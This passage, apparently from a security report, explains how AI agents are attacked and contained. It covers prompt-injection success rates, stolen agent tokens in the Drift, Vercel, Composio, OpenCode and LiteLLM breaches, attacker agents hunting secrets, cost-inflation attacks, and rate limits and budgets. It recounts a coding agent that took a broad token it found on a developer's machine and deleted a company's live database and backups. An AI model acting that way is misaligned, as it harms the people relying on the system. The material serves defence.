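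The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often fail for the same reason. In NIST's exercise, five attacks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, had an average success rate of 57% on the first attempt. When NIST tried each attack 25 times, the average rose only to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would be less than one in a billion.

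One explanation is that the average combined easy and hard tasks. If four of the five attacks always worked eventually and the fifth never did, the average would never exceed 80%, no matter how often NIST repeated them. An average rate therefore cannot simply be used as *p* in the formula.

A 1% rate could also mean that an attack always works on one assistant in a hundred, perhaps because of how its owner configured it, and never on the other 99. Repeating the attack on the same assistant would then be pointless. This would make little difference to an attacker with many targets, because the average number of successes is the number of attempts times the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. At 1%, emails to 10,000 assistants would produce 100 successes on average.

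The formula also doesn't account for learning by attackers or defenders. Later attempts are more likely to succeed if attackers change their wording after each failure, as NIST's testers did, and less likely if defenders notice a run of strange emails and block the sender.

### Better-trained models or safer systems

Training affects how well a model resists these attacks. NIST found the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more resistant to known attacks than the previous version. The sharp differences between models in the Gray Swan contest also suggest that developers' choices matter. More capable models were not consistently more resistant, so developers probably have to work on resistance directly rather than wait for better models to bring it.

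Someone who expects training to solve the problem could reasonably object that the published tests predate today's best models. An attack that needs thousands of attempts is also much less useful to a criminal than one that works four times out of five, and failed attempts give defenders a chance to notice.

Invariant argues that no amount of training can be enough, because a model's developer cannot know the security needs of every organisation that will use it. For example, a model cannot tell from a salary figure which repositories are allowed to contain it. A company can state its rules in the prompt, but Dong and colleagues found that models often broke rules they had been given. They propose a monitor outside the model that checks each value in a tool call before the call runs. In a small trial with recorded calls, the monitor blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed all three permitted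 ones.

The two views disagree mostly about how low the attack success rate can go. The acceptable rate depends on what the agent can do. One in 10,000 might be acceptable for an assistant that only summarises public web pages. But if the assistant can export a customer database, an attacker who sends it 10,000 emails would expect one success, which may be enough to expose every record.

Nobody has shown that a model can make successful injections rare enough for the second assistant to be safe. The ReLeak attacks worked in the autumn of 2026 on a product whose maker had known about the problem for well over a year and had put several defences in place. For now, a company that connects an agent to valuable data should assume that some injections will succeed and choose a model that makes them rare. When Anthropic learned that Claude could leak a user's details through links, it removed the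 tool's ability to follow those links rather than rely on retraining the model to refuse.

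## What happens when the tokens that agents use are stolen?

An attacker who holds an agent's bearer token or API key can send requests straight to the service. Steering the agent by email instead would require the attacker to write text that the model will follow, wait for the agent to read it and hope that no filter removes it.

Someone who steals the token for the sales assistant's database account can export every record the account is allowed to read. The model's training can't prevent this, because the thief doesn't use the model. A confirmation prompt in the host application and a rule that keeps outside text away from private data don't help either, since both act only on the agent's own calls. Only the limits that the database itself enforces, such as the token's scope and expiry, still apply.

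Attacks that use stolen tokens also depend much less on luck. An injection that works once in a hundred attempts has to reach many agents, whereas a valid token works on the first request and keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it (makes it invalid early). Short lifetimes and audience rules reduce what a thief gains from one token, but they help less if the thief can get into the place where a company stores all its tokens.

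### One store for many customers

A connector company that serves thousands of customers has to store their tokens in a form it can recover, because it has to send the real tokens to the mail service. It therefore can't store only hashes of them, as a website can with passwords. Hashes are scrambled values that let the site check a password without storing it. The company can encrypt the tokens, but its own software must be able to decrypt them, and an attacker who controls that software may be able to do the same.

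AI gateways have the same weakness. A gateway sits between a company's applications and the AI models they use, and it holds the keys for all those models. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, one break-in at a gateway can expose the credentials and services behind it.

A specialist may still guard tokens better than its customers would. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance per year of losing its agents' tokens if it stores them itself. On average, ten companies a year would lose them. If all 1,000 use one connector company instead, and it has a 0.5% chance per year of a break-in that exposes its whole store, the average falls to five. But the losses would come all at once, with all 1,000 companies losing their tokens in one year out of 200 on average and none losing them in the other years. After a break-in, they would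 all have to revoke and replace their tokens and investigate the theft in the same week, with help from the same supplier. A store that large also attracts attackers who would ignore one small firm, so the chance of a break-in may rise above 0.5%.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, made by Salesloft. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group that Google tracks as UNC6395 used OAuth tokens associated with Drift to enter those businesses' Salesforce accounts. The thefts ran from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August.

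The group counted each victim's accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported data in bulk. It then searched the data for more secrets, including passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google's analysts think the group's main aim was to collect credentials. Support cases are likely to contain them because customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into requests for help. A business whose Salesforce data was stolen therefore had to check every system whose credentials might have been in it.

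On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens, along with the refresh tokens that could have been used to get new ones. The group had deleted its query jobs, but Salesforce's logs remained, so victims could look for evidence of what it had taken. The group did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Google's report does not explain how the group obtained the tokens.

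Salesloft at first indicated that the campaign had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. Google corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the group had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection to users' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

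Each mailbox token carried one person's authority, so the stolen tokens gave the group access only to accounts that someone had connected to Drift, and not to anyone else's mail at the same company.

The usual figure for the campaign, 700 organisations, comes from Austin Larsen of Google, whom CyberScoop quotes as being aware of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". The figure does not establish that all of them lost data.

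### Context.ai and Vercel

Vercel hosts its customers' websites and applications. On 19 April 2026, it disclosed a break-in that began at Context.ai, which makes an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. According to Vercel's bulletin, last updated on 16 October when it closed the incident (Vercel, 2026), an attacker compromised Context.ai and used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account at Vercel. From there, the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account and then into one of the company's internal environments, and decrypted some of the environment variables that customers had stored.

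An environment variable is a named setting that an application reads when it runs, often an API key or database password. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker decrypted variables without that mark. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive" even when they hold secrets, and it told customers to treat any unmarked API keys, tokens, database credentials and signing keys as potentially exposed.

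Vercel first found a limited subset of affected customers. It then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional affected accounts. It also found a few customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise, which it does not believe started on its systems. Vercel, working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes.

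Vercel does not say how many customers were affected, when the attacker first got in, or whether the data was sold. It also does not explain how access to Context.ai led to control of an employee's Google account. It says that Context.ai's Google Workspace OAuth app was part of a broader compromise that may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. This suggests that tokens were stolen, though Vercel doesn't specify which credential the attacker used.

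### Composio

Composio supplies connectors to companies that build agents. If one of those companies offers its users a GitHub connection, Composio may hold the tokens for it, even though the users never dealt with Composio. On 21 May 2026, an attacker reached some of those tokens through Composio's own agent.

According to Composio (2026), the attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, until one gave a foothold in an internal agentic tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its infrastructure and report failed connectors. The attacker abused it to gain greater access to the automated systems that repair connectors, then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs its customers' tools. Chaining these steps eventually let the attacker run any code in that sandbox.

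Composio does not say whether the attacker steered the monitoring agent's model with injected text or exploited ordinary software around it. It also does not explain how the attacker went from running code to reading tokens. Tools need credentials for the services they call, so the sandbox was probably a good place to look for tokens.

The attacker also used some employees' stolen Gmail tokens to get into secondary Composio systems that let people sign in through a link sent by email. A token for reading email can therefore give access to systems unrelated to email. Composio now advises companies to turn off such sign-in links for secondary systems.

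Almost all the leaked connections were to GitHub. Composio counts 5,001 of these, 12 to Gmail and a handful to other services, many of which were its own test accounts. Its full list adds up to 5,042, or about 0.3% of all active connections, which implies that Composio held around 1.7 million. The break-in exposed a small part of the store, whereas the invented example assumed that a break-in would expose everything or nothing.

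One leaked GitHub token was Composio's own and gave access to the code of its live product. The company then obscured the code, starting with its sign-in systems, to keep the attacker from studying it for further weaknesses.

Composio also found that the attacker probably had access to a cache containing 5,241 API keys, which Composio's customers use to call Composio itself. The company considers these keys more likely than its other keys to have leaked, but has not confirmed that anyone took them, so they don't belong in the same count as the GitHub connections, which are a confirmed loss. One of these keys could also matter more than one GitHub token, because before the incident Composio's API could return the access token for a connected account, depending on the customer's settings. The API now hides those tokens regardless of the settings.

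### What it took to revoke the tokens

Composio revoked every connection on its list and, as a precaution, all of its users' GitHub tokens. It widened the effort as the investigation went on. The type of credential determined how much Composio could do alone.

| Credential | What Composio did | What others had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Users' OAuth tokens | Revoked those it could, across about 100 services | Users had to reconnect their accounts |
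| OAuth tokens that a provider will not revoke | Told customers which cases to look for | The customer's administrator had to remove the app |
| API keys that users had typed in | Revoked them at the few services that allow it, and contacted more than 50 providers | Users had to replace the remaining keys at each provider |
| Customers' keys for Composio | Deleted every key created before 11 p.m. on 22 May | Customers had to create new keys |

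The events in the last row caused much of the disruption. Early on 23 May, Composio first warned customers that their keys might have leaked, and it deleted the old keys at 11 p.m. the same day. Any customer who hadn't made a new key within those 18 hours lost service. Composio had already revoked the 5,241 cached keys without waiting, and it acknowledges this might have interrupted customers' live products. It also took its dashboard offline while it worked on the sign-in code.

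As another precaution, Composio restricted each customer's existing keys to the IP addresses the customer had used to call it in the two weeks before the incident. Requests from any other address got a 403 error, which would stop a thief elsewhere but also blocked legitimate customers whose address had changed or who had connected through a private network.

Composio says it cannot revoke some connections, which it puts at under 5%. Google, for example, refuses to revoke some working tokens for apps that a company's administrator has approved. Composio does not specify whether the 5% refers to all active connections. If it does, up to about 84,000 connections cannot be revoked, far more than are known to have leaked, although there is no evidence that the attacker took any of the connections Composio cannot revoke.

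Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) describes how the incident affected Hyperagent, a Composio customer that runs an agent service. Late on 21 May, the company heard that a few of its own customers' GitHub tokens had leaked. Two days later, it found further unusual activity in its Composio account and disabled every connection that went through Composio. Some of its customers had entered API keys for services such as Telegram. Neither Hyperagent nor Composio could invalidate those keys, so each customer had to replace them through the service itself.

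Both companies warn users that disconnecting an account in Hyperagent, or deleting a connection in Composio, can remove that company's copy of the credential but leave the credential valid. A thief with another copy can keep using it.

Hyperagent responded by encouraging customers to connect services to it directly. This removes the intermediary, but Hyperagent then stores the credentials itself. Customers benefit if Hyperagent protects the credentials at least as well as Composio did. They also benefit because Hyperagent's store is probably a smaller target.

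### Keys that pay for AI models

A stolen key for an AI model can be worth money even if it gives no access to private data, because whoever uses it can run the model at the owner's expense.

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Its online service, OpenCode Console, stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and attaches them to the team's requests, so team members don't have to see the keys. This is sensible within one team, but it means Console holds the keys of many teams. Poireault (2026) reports in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that on the night of 16 October someone broke into an old system that OpenCode was about to retire. The company said the breach affected 1.4% of Console's users, but it has not published the total number of users.

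Users soon noticed charges they hadn't made. InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці* (2026) reports charges of hundreds of dollars, and in some cases more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed had leaked, and OpenAI worked with OpenCode to refund its customers.

OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. It takes an enormous number of requests, which thieves could bill to the owners of stolen keys. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) notes that this motive remains unproven and that sceptics think it was an ordinary breach. The charges would look much the same if the thieves had sold the access or used it for other work.

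A breach at LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, would have been easier to prevent. In May 2026 the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool that it used to run agents. It noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that an attacker used the key in October and found a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers where people installed it.

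That version was available for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, since one company's automated systems may download a package many times. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials gave access to.

### Attackers' agents that look for secrets

Attackers have long used simple scripts to search for exposed keys, and these scripts can already be very fast. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes planting fake AWS credentials that triggered an alert when used. Over six days, one operator with six rented machines stole 53 of them. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried to use the credentials to run the cheapest model on Amazon's AI service. The operator's script requested the files where AI coding tools and agents commonly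 keep their keys, but nothing it did required a language model.

An agent can do more with what it finds than a script, which tries only the steps its author foresaw. The agent can read an unfamiliar file, work out which service a key belongs to and choose what to try next. Many attackers now use ARTEX, an open-source framework in which agents carry out penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes criminals with little technical skill using it to attack many targets at once. In one case, attackers who compromised the backup service of the software company ConnectWise gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers'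 systems.

Some attackers use ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, according to Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026). An application secret is in effect the application's password. A thief with the secret may be able to get new tokens in the application's name whenever the old ones expire, so short token lifetimes don't help until someone replaces the secret. In the cases Microsoft observed, the attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to take further actions inside the victims' organisations.

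Agents also search for keys in AI applications that companies have left open to the internet. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that MadPot, the company's network of decoy systems, received requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The requests contained the agents' working memory, so Amazon could read parts of the attackers' campaigns. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* names two of the targets, LiteLLM and the AI application builder Dify. The attackers wanted the keys these programs use to call AI models and other services.

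TechnoEdge's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) adds that the attackers ran their agents on stolen API keys and had them look for more, including on GitHub and in public software libraries. The keys' owners were therefore paying for attacks on other people, and each new key could help fund the search for more.

Amazon's evidence comes from decoys, so it shows what the attackers tried to do but not how many keys they stole from real companies. Other sources offer better evidence of successful attacks. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report very rapid growth in successful attacks over three weeks in November, after their employer, Wiz, had linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms to the same trend. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft and the FBI report similar activity. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six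 groups that have used the ARTEX framework, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, and says it speeds up work they already did.

In December, Amazon described an attacker's agent that found a decoy MCP server whose tools appeared to return cloud credentials. According to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026), the agent requested the list of tools, picked the one that returned credentials and was testing them within ten seconds. It found the credentials by using the tool descriptions, which also help legitimate agents choose tools.

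Companies also have less time to correct a mistake. The median time before an attack on AI software reached one of Amazon's new decoys fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, according to *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026). A developer who accidentally publishes a key in the evening and plans to replace it in the morning may well be too late.

Attackers' use of AI agents makes it harder to judge who was behind an attack. Vercel and Composio both called their attackers highly skilled, partly because the attackers moved fast and knew the companies' APIs well. An agent can read API documentation in seconds and test the API without a break, so speed and familiarity are now weaker evidence of a person's skill. Composio thought its attacker probably had help from advanced AI.

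### Where each chain could have been cut

In most of these cases, the first secret led to others. Salesforce records contained passwords, an employee's account led to customers' keys, and a master key led to a token for all of LiteLLM's code. The damage depended more on which other secrets the holder of the first credential could read than on what that credential was for.

Early notices also tended to be incomplete. Salesloft, Vercel and Composio all found more affected accounts or connections after their first notice. A customer who replaces only the credentials named in that notice may leave others exposed for days, so replacing every credential the supplier held is safer, even though many replacements will prove unnecessary.

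One control in each case would probably have stopped the attack or limited the loss, though none was certain to.

| Incident | Control | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Accept Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers | The attacker sends requests from inside Drift's systems |
| Vercel | Make every stored secret unreadable by default | The attacker reads secrets from a running application |
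| Composio | Give the monitoring agent no access to the repair systems | The attacker gets in through employees' mailboxes |
| LiteLLM | Revoke the key as soon as the file is found | Someone copies the key and uses it first |
| OpenCode | Put a spending limit on each stored key | The thief spends up to the limit on every key |

A list allowing only Drift's own addresses would have excluded the ones Google published, which belonged to rented cloud servers and to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Composio introduced this kind of restriction for its customers' keys after its break-in, but it locked out some legitimate customers.

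The Composio row is less certain, because the company has not explained exactly how the attacker moved from one system to the next. A tool that reports broken connectors needs to read error messages and send alerts. If Composio had limited it to those two tasks and required a person to approve each repair that changed a tool, the attacker would have needed another way to reach the sandbox. Requiring approval would also have slowed repairs, and Composio presumably automated them to avoid that delay.

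LiteLLM's control would have taken the least effort. The company knew in May which key it had published and had about five months to replace it before anyone is known to have used it.

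## How can agents be used to disrupt a service, and what do rate limits prevent?

Attackers can use an agent's API access to make a service slow, expensive or unavailable, even if they never take any data. An agent can cause this kind of disruption in four ways:

- It makes so many calls that the service has no capacity left for anyone else.
- It makes a few calls that are each costly to serve, such as an export of the whole customer database.
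- It gets stuck in a loop, or starts other agents that make calls of their own, and runs up a bill.
- It makes a single destructive call, such as one that deletes a database.

Rate limits cap how many requests a caller can make, or how much work those requests can take, in a given period. They work well against floods of calls. They help against calls that each take a lot of work only if they measure that work, and they don't stop an agent from disrupting a service with a single deletion.

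OWASP also keeps a list of API risks, and the 2023 edition includes "unrestricted resource consumption". *Unrestricted Resource Consumption*, a guide that reproduces OWASP's text, lists eight limits and counts an API as vulnerable if any of them is missing or badly set. They include how long a request may run, how many operations it may contain, how many records it may return and how much the API may spend with outside providers. The guide also recommends limiting requests per minute, but that is not one of the eight. The 2019 version of the entry had "rate limiting" in its name. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* quotes OWASP's release notes, which say the entry now puts more emphasis on the resources consumed than on the pace of consumption.

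### What a token bucket lets through

Many APIs limit calls with a token bucket. Its tokens are call permits, unrelated to OAuth tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* per second. Each call uses one permit, and the service refuses calls when the bucket is empty.

At most *b* + *rt* calls can get through in *t* seconds, because the bucket starts with no more than *b* permits and gains no more than *rt*. Suppose the sales assistant's customer database uses *b* = 20 and *r* = 1 per second. In ten minutes, it accepts at most 20 + 1 × 600 = 620 calls. This limit is reasonable for looking up customers one at a time, because a salesperson can open 20 records at once and the database never has to sustain much more than one call per second.

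The same limit is far too loose for exports. If each call returns 2,000 rows, an agent can export 1.24 million rows (620 × 2,000) in ten minutes without having a call refused.

The database could instead require one permit for each row. With a bucket of 2,000 permits that refills at one per second, it would release at most 2,600 rows in ten minutes. One full export empties the bucket, and the next has to wait about 33 minutes while the bucket refills.

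A patient thief can still take everything while staying under this cap. At one row per second, or 86,400 rows a day, taking the same 1.24 million rows would last a little over two weeks. Any limit that keeps refilling delays the theft but doesn't prevent it, and the delay helps only if someone notices or the credential expires before the theft is complete.

A lower limit would slow the theft further. If a salesperson normally opens about 50 customer records a day, the company could allow 200 rows a day, and the theft would take 17 years. But a salesperson preparing a mailing to 5,000 customers would have to ask for an exception.

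Counting rows isn't enough either, because a call that pays a refund or deletes a record may return none. The company therefore needs separate limits on rows, money and irreversible actions. For some irreversible actions, the right limit may be zero unless a person approves the call.

### Whose calls the limit counts

A company can apply a limit to a user, an agent, a credential or a tool, and each choice leaves a different gap.

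| Limit applies to | What it contains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| User | Heavy use through one person's assistant | The service sees only a shared account |
| Agent | One agent that keeps making calls | The agent starts others, each with its own limit |
| Credential | A thief with one stolen token | The thief has many tokens |
| Tool | Overuse of one costly operation | Another tool can do the same thing |

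Services also often limit calls by IP address. *API 04:2023 — Unlimited Resource Consumption* advises using tokens or other identifiers where possible, because callers can forge addresses. Limits by address are also a problem with connectors, because a connector company may send requests for thousands of customers from the same few servers.

Rate limits meant to apply to each caller don't work when callers share credentials. Suppose 300 salespeople share the sales assistant's database account. If the database allows that account 20 calls at once and one per second after that, a single hijacked assistant can use up the allowance and lock out the other 299.

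If the company multiplied the limit by 300 so that everyone could work, one hijacked assistant could make 300 × 620 = 186,000 calls in ten minutes. If each salesperson instead had a separate credential with the original limit, an attacker would have to hijack all 300 assistants to make that many calls.

The host application can identify which salesperson is making a request, so it can count calls for each user even when the database can't. A per-user limit contains a hijacked assistant but not a thief who has stolen the shared token, so the account itself still needs a limit.

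### How an agent runs up a bill

Companies usually pay for AI models by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The whole conversation goes back to the model at each step, so the company pays again for every earlier tool result, although many providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

If the first request contains *P* text tokens and each tool result adds *T*, the model reads *NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T* text tokens over *N* steps. If *P* and *T* are both 1,000, ten steps come to 55,000 tokens and twenty steps to 210,000, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total.

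Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured how much an attacker could make a victim pay in this way. The core of their study was 243 sessions with six model families. The attacker controlled a tool that the victim had already approved and used its output to drive up the cost. In almost all the sessions, the attacker changed nothing else. Among the sessions with a listed price, the most expensive of 69 attacks cost $3.404, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. The attacks averaged $0.82, so 10,000 of them would cost about $8,200.

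The ordinary sessions involved a different task, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's text. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had attacked and ordinary sessions follow the same four steps. The most expensive attack added only 25% to the cost with one provider and 31% with another. Much of the damage in the longer sessions probably came from keeping the agent working.

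Agents can keep working for a very long time. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack by a dishonest customer of a business software company. The customer pays a flat subscription, while the company pays for the model and the tool calls. On one set of tasks, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 normally made 29 API requests. Under attack it made about 2,722, nearly 94 times as many, and still completed the task. The agent made the extra requests by repeatedly checking on background work after it had finished the customer's original task.

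Many of the attacked runs ended only when they reached the experiment's cap. The effect varied widely, and on another set of tasks the number of calls less than doubled with every model. Yu and colleagues selected the tasks and simulated the background work, so their results show that this can happen but don't measure how often it would happen to a real company.

Attacks on agents can also slow service for other users of the same computers. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a tool server they controlled to attack agents running six models. In the most extreme case, the model's average output rose 658-fold, from 87 text tokens per request to about 57,000. An ordinary workload on the same hardware slowed by about half on average. This was a simulation on a single machine, and a large provider could spread the load, but a company that runs its own models may have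 little spare capacity.

Some agents can get stuck in loops without an attacker. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep making costly calls without a reliable limit, and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model until it stopped requesting tools, with nothing else to end the loop, and each web search made the conversation longer.

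Those 47 projects are fewer than 1% of the total, but the scan may have missed others. Most of the common agent frameworks already let developers limit the number of steps, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave the limit out, set it badly or apply it to a part of the program that doesn't contain the loop.

### Budgets, concurrency caps and circuit breakers

A budget for each task puts a firm limit on these losses. The host can cap the calls, time and money that each user request may use, and stop the agent when it reaches any of these caps.

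The call budget has to cover every agent that works on the task. Suppose one agent starts three others, and each new agent starts three more, for three rounds in total. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If each has its own limit of 25 calls, together they can make 1,000 calls without any agent exceeding its limit. A shared budget could cap the whole group at 100 calls.

A concurrency cap limits how many calls may run at the same time. A rate limit doesn't do this if the calls are slow. The token bucket with *b* = 20 and *r* = 1 accepts up to 80 calls in a minute, so if each call starts a report that takes a minute to produce, the database may be working on about 80 at once. A cap of five would let five run and queue or refuse the rest. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in its list of risks for language model applications, also recommends limiting the number of queued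 actions, since a long queue can itself overload a system.

A circuit breaker stops further calls when some measure, such as errors or spending, passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues used one that stopped a session once its cost passed a set amount ($0.10 in the middle of three settings). They combined it with limits on text, conversation growth and tool calls. When they replayed 41 recorded attacks, these controls stopped all of them under every setting.

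A recorded attacker can't adapt, so the replay was an easy test. Zhang and colleagues also built seven artificial sessions to test the separate limits, most of them designed to avoid the growth check. The controls stopped all seven, and the most expensive had cost $0.105 by then. It exceeded the $0.10 limit because the breaker adds up the cost after each call and can only block the next one. A more expensive call could exceed the limit by much more.

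Few tool suppliers build in such limits. Zhang and colleagues fully reviewed the code of 95 public MCP repositories and found at least one of their four kinds of safeguard in 17. Only one repository limited cost. The researchers argue that the host should enforce the limits, and the maintainers of MCP's Python software kit said the same when the team reported the problem. But the review covered servers and the software that connects them, so it doesn't show how many hosts lack a budget.

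Zhou and colleagues found that budgets capping text and tool calls kept the cost down but often didn't stop the attack, which used as much of the budget as it could.

### When limits shut out honest users

A tight limit can help an attacker disrupt a service. If an attacker makes a salesperson's assistant use up its daily budget by nine in the morning, the salesperson has no assistant for the rest of the day. Without a budget, the victim would keep paying instead. OWASP's API list therefore treats a limit that is too low as a weakness, just like one that is too high. Other defences can also cause outages, as happened to Composio's customers when it revoked their keys.

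Fixed limits can fail even without an attack. One setting that Zhang and colleagues tested allowed only five consecutive steps with tool calls. In one test, it interrupted all 60 honest tasks because each needed between eight and twelve steps. When they changed the rule to account for how fast the conversation was growing, it interrupted none of the 60, although the $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven.

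In another test, agents on a fixed budget of $0.10 completed 13 of 24 honest tasks. The budget interrupted nine others, each after the agent had passed nine of the task's ten milestones. The company would have paid for nearly all the work on those nine tasks and received no finished result. A real agent stopped at that point might also leave only some of the necessary records changed.

Agents completed 22 of the 24 tasks when the host could raise the budget to as much as $0.16 after checking that they had made progress. The host did not rely on the model's claim of progress. Because these agents could also spend more, the experiment can't show whether checking progress was better than just setting a higher limit.

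A company can reduce the harm by measuring how much legitimate tasks use before it sets a limit, and by leaving the agent a few calls to finish or undo its last change. It can also slow the agent down before refusing its calls. *Unrestricted Resource Consumption* recommends that a refusal include the limit and when it resets. The host can then wait until the reset instead of letting the agent retry immediately and add to the load.

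### One valid call that deleted a database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single API call removed the database and its volume-level backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

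The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to a report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used a long-lived token it had found on a developer's machine. The token covered the whole account, as Railway (2026) later explained, so it also worked on the live system.

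Even a token bucket with room for one permit would have let this call through. The request had a valid credential, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, notes that the API handled it just as it would a call from an ordinary deployment script.

Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had run into this problem less than two weeks earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, the customer asked about recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, then extended the 48-hour delay to the API and announced the change on 1 May.

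With delayed deletion, the service marks the volume with a later deletion time. A background process removes the data only when that time arrives, so the owner can cancel until then. This protects against a mistaken agent or an attacker, as long as neither can skip the delay.

Railway doesn't let customers shorten the 48-hour wait before a deleted volume is erased. In August, a user complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that every attempt to delete a volume seemed to succeed but the volume was still there. Railway's support bot explained that the volume was still in its 48-hour wait and that staff could not speed this up. The rule is inconvenient for someone who needs to erase data quickly, but an agent or thief with the right token could also use an option to skip the wait.

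The delay helps only if someone notices in time. PocketOS would have noticed at once, because its service stopped working. But if an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone is back at work.

Backups cover a longer period, provided the call that deletes the original can't also delete them. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as the live data, so the same call could delete both. A backup is safer in a separate account, where the agent's credentials can't delete it. Restoring it still loses any changes made since the last copy, which could be a full day's bookings if the company backs up nightly.

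A service can hold emails and payments for a few minutes before sending them. After that, the company depends on the recipient to delete the message or return the money, because delayed deletions and backups can't reverse either one.

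## How far do narrow, short-lived credentials limit the damage?

Cursor's agent could delete PocketOS's live database because the token it had found covered the company's whole Railway account. If the token had covered only the staging environment, the same call would have failed. A service enforces a token's limits no matter who presents it, so the limits restrain thieves and hijacked agents as well as agents that make mistakes. How much damage they prevent depends on which limits the token has and how the attacker obtained it.

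### A day-long token and a ten-minute token

Suppose the sales assistant's customer database holds one million records and returns 2,000 per call, with the same rate limit as before (20 calls at once, then one per second). A thief with a token for the whole database needs 500 calls, or eight minutes, to copy everything.

The table compares four tokens. One thief uses the token as soon as the server issues it, and another finds it an hour later.

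| Token | Used at once | Found an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Whole database, one day | 1,000,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
| Whole database, ten minutes | 1,000,000 records | None |
| One record, one day | One record | One record |
| One record, ten minutes | One record | None |

Cutting a token's lifetime from a day to ten minutes doesn't protect any records from a thief who uses the token while it is valid. Even with five minutes left, the thief can make 320 calls and copy 640,000 records. Expiry does protect against someone who later finds old tokens in logs and configuration files. It would have made LiteLLM's published key useless months before the attacker used it, but it would not have hindered the operator who tried hrbrmstr's planted credentials within ten seconds.

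Either thief gets only one record from a stolen one-record token. A thief who stays inside the assistant's software can copy each new token as it arrives, but gets only the records the salesperson opens. If that is 50 a day, copying the whole database would take almost 55 years.

That calculation assumes the thief can't request tokens. If the thief also has the credential the assistant uses to get them, a short program could request a new record every second and finish in less than twelve days. To prevent this, the authorisation server would have to detect the unusual number of requests and refuse them.

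Many services can't issue such a narrow token. An ordinary OAuth scope is a fixed string that usually covers an operation on every record the account can reach. NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets an application describe the access it wants in much finer detail. The database has to interpret and enforce that detail, so the assistant's developer can't adopt the extension alone.

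### What audience and expiry leave open

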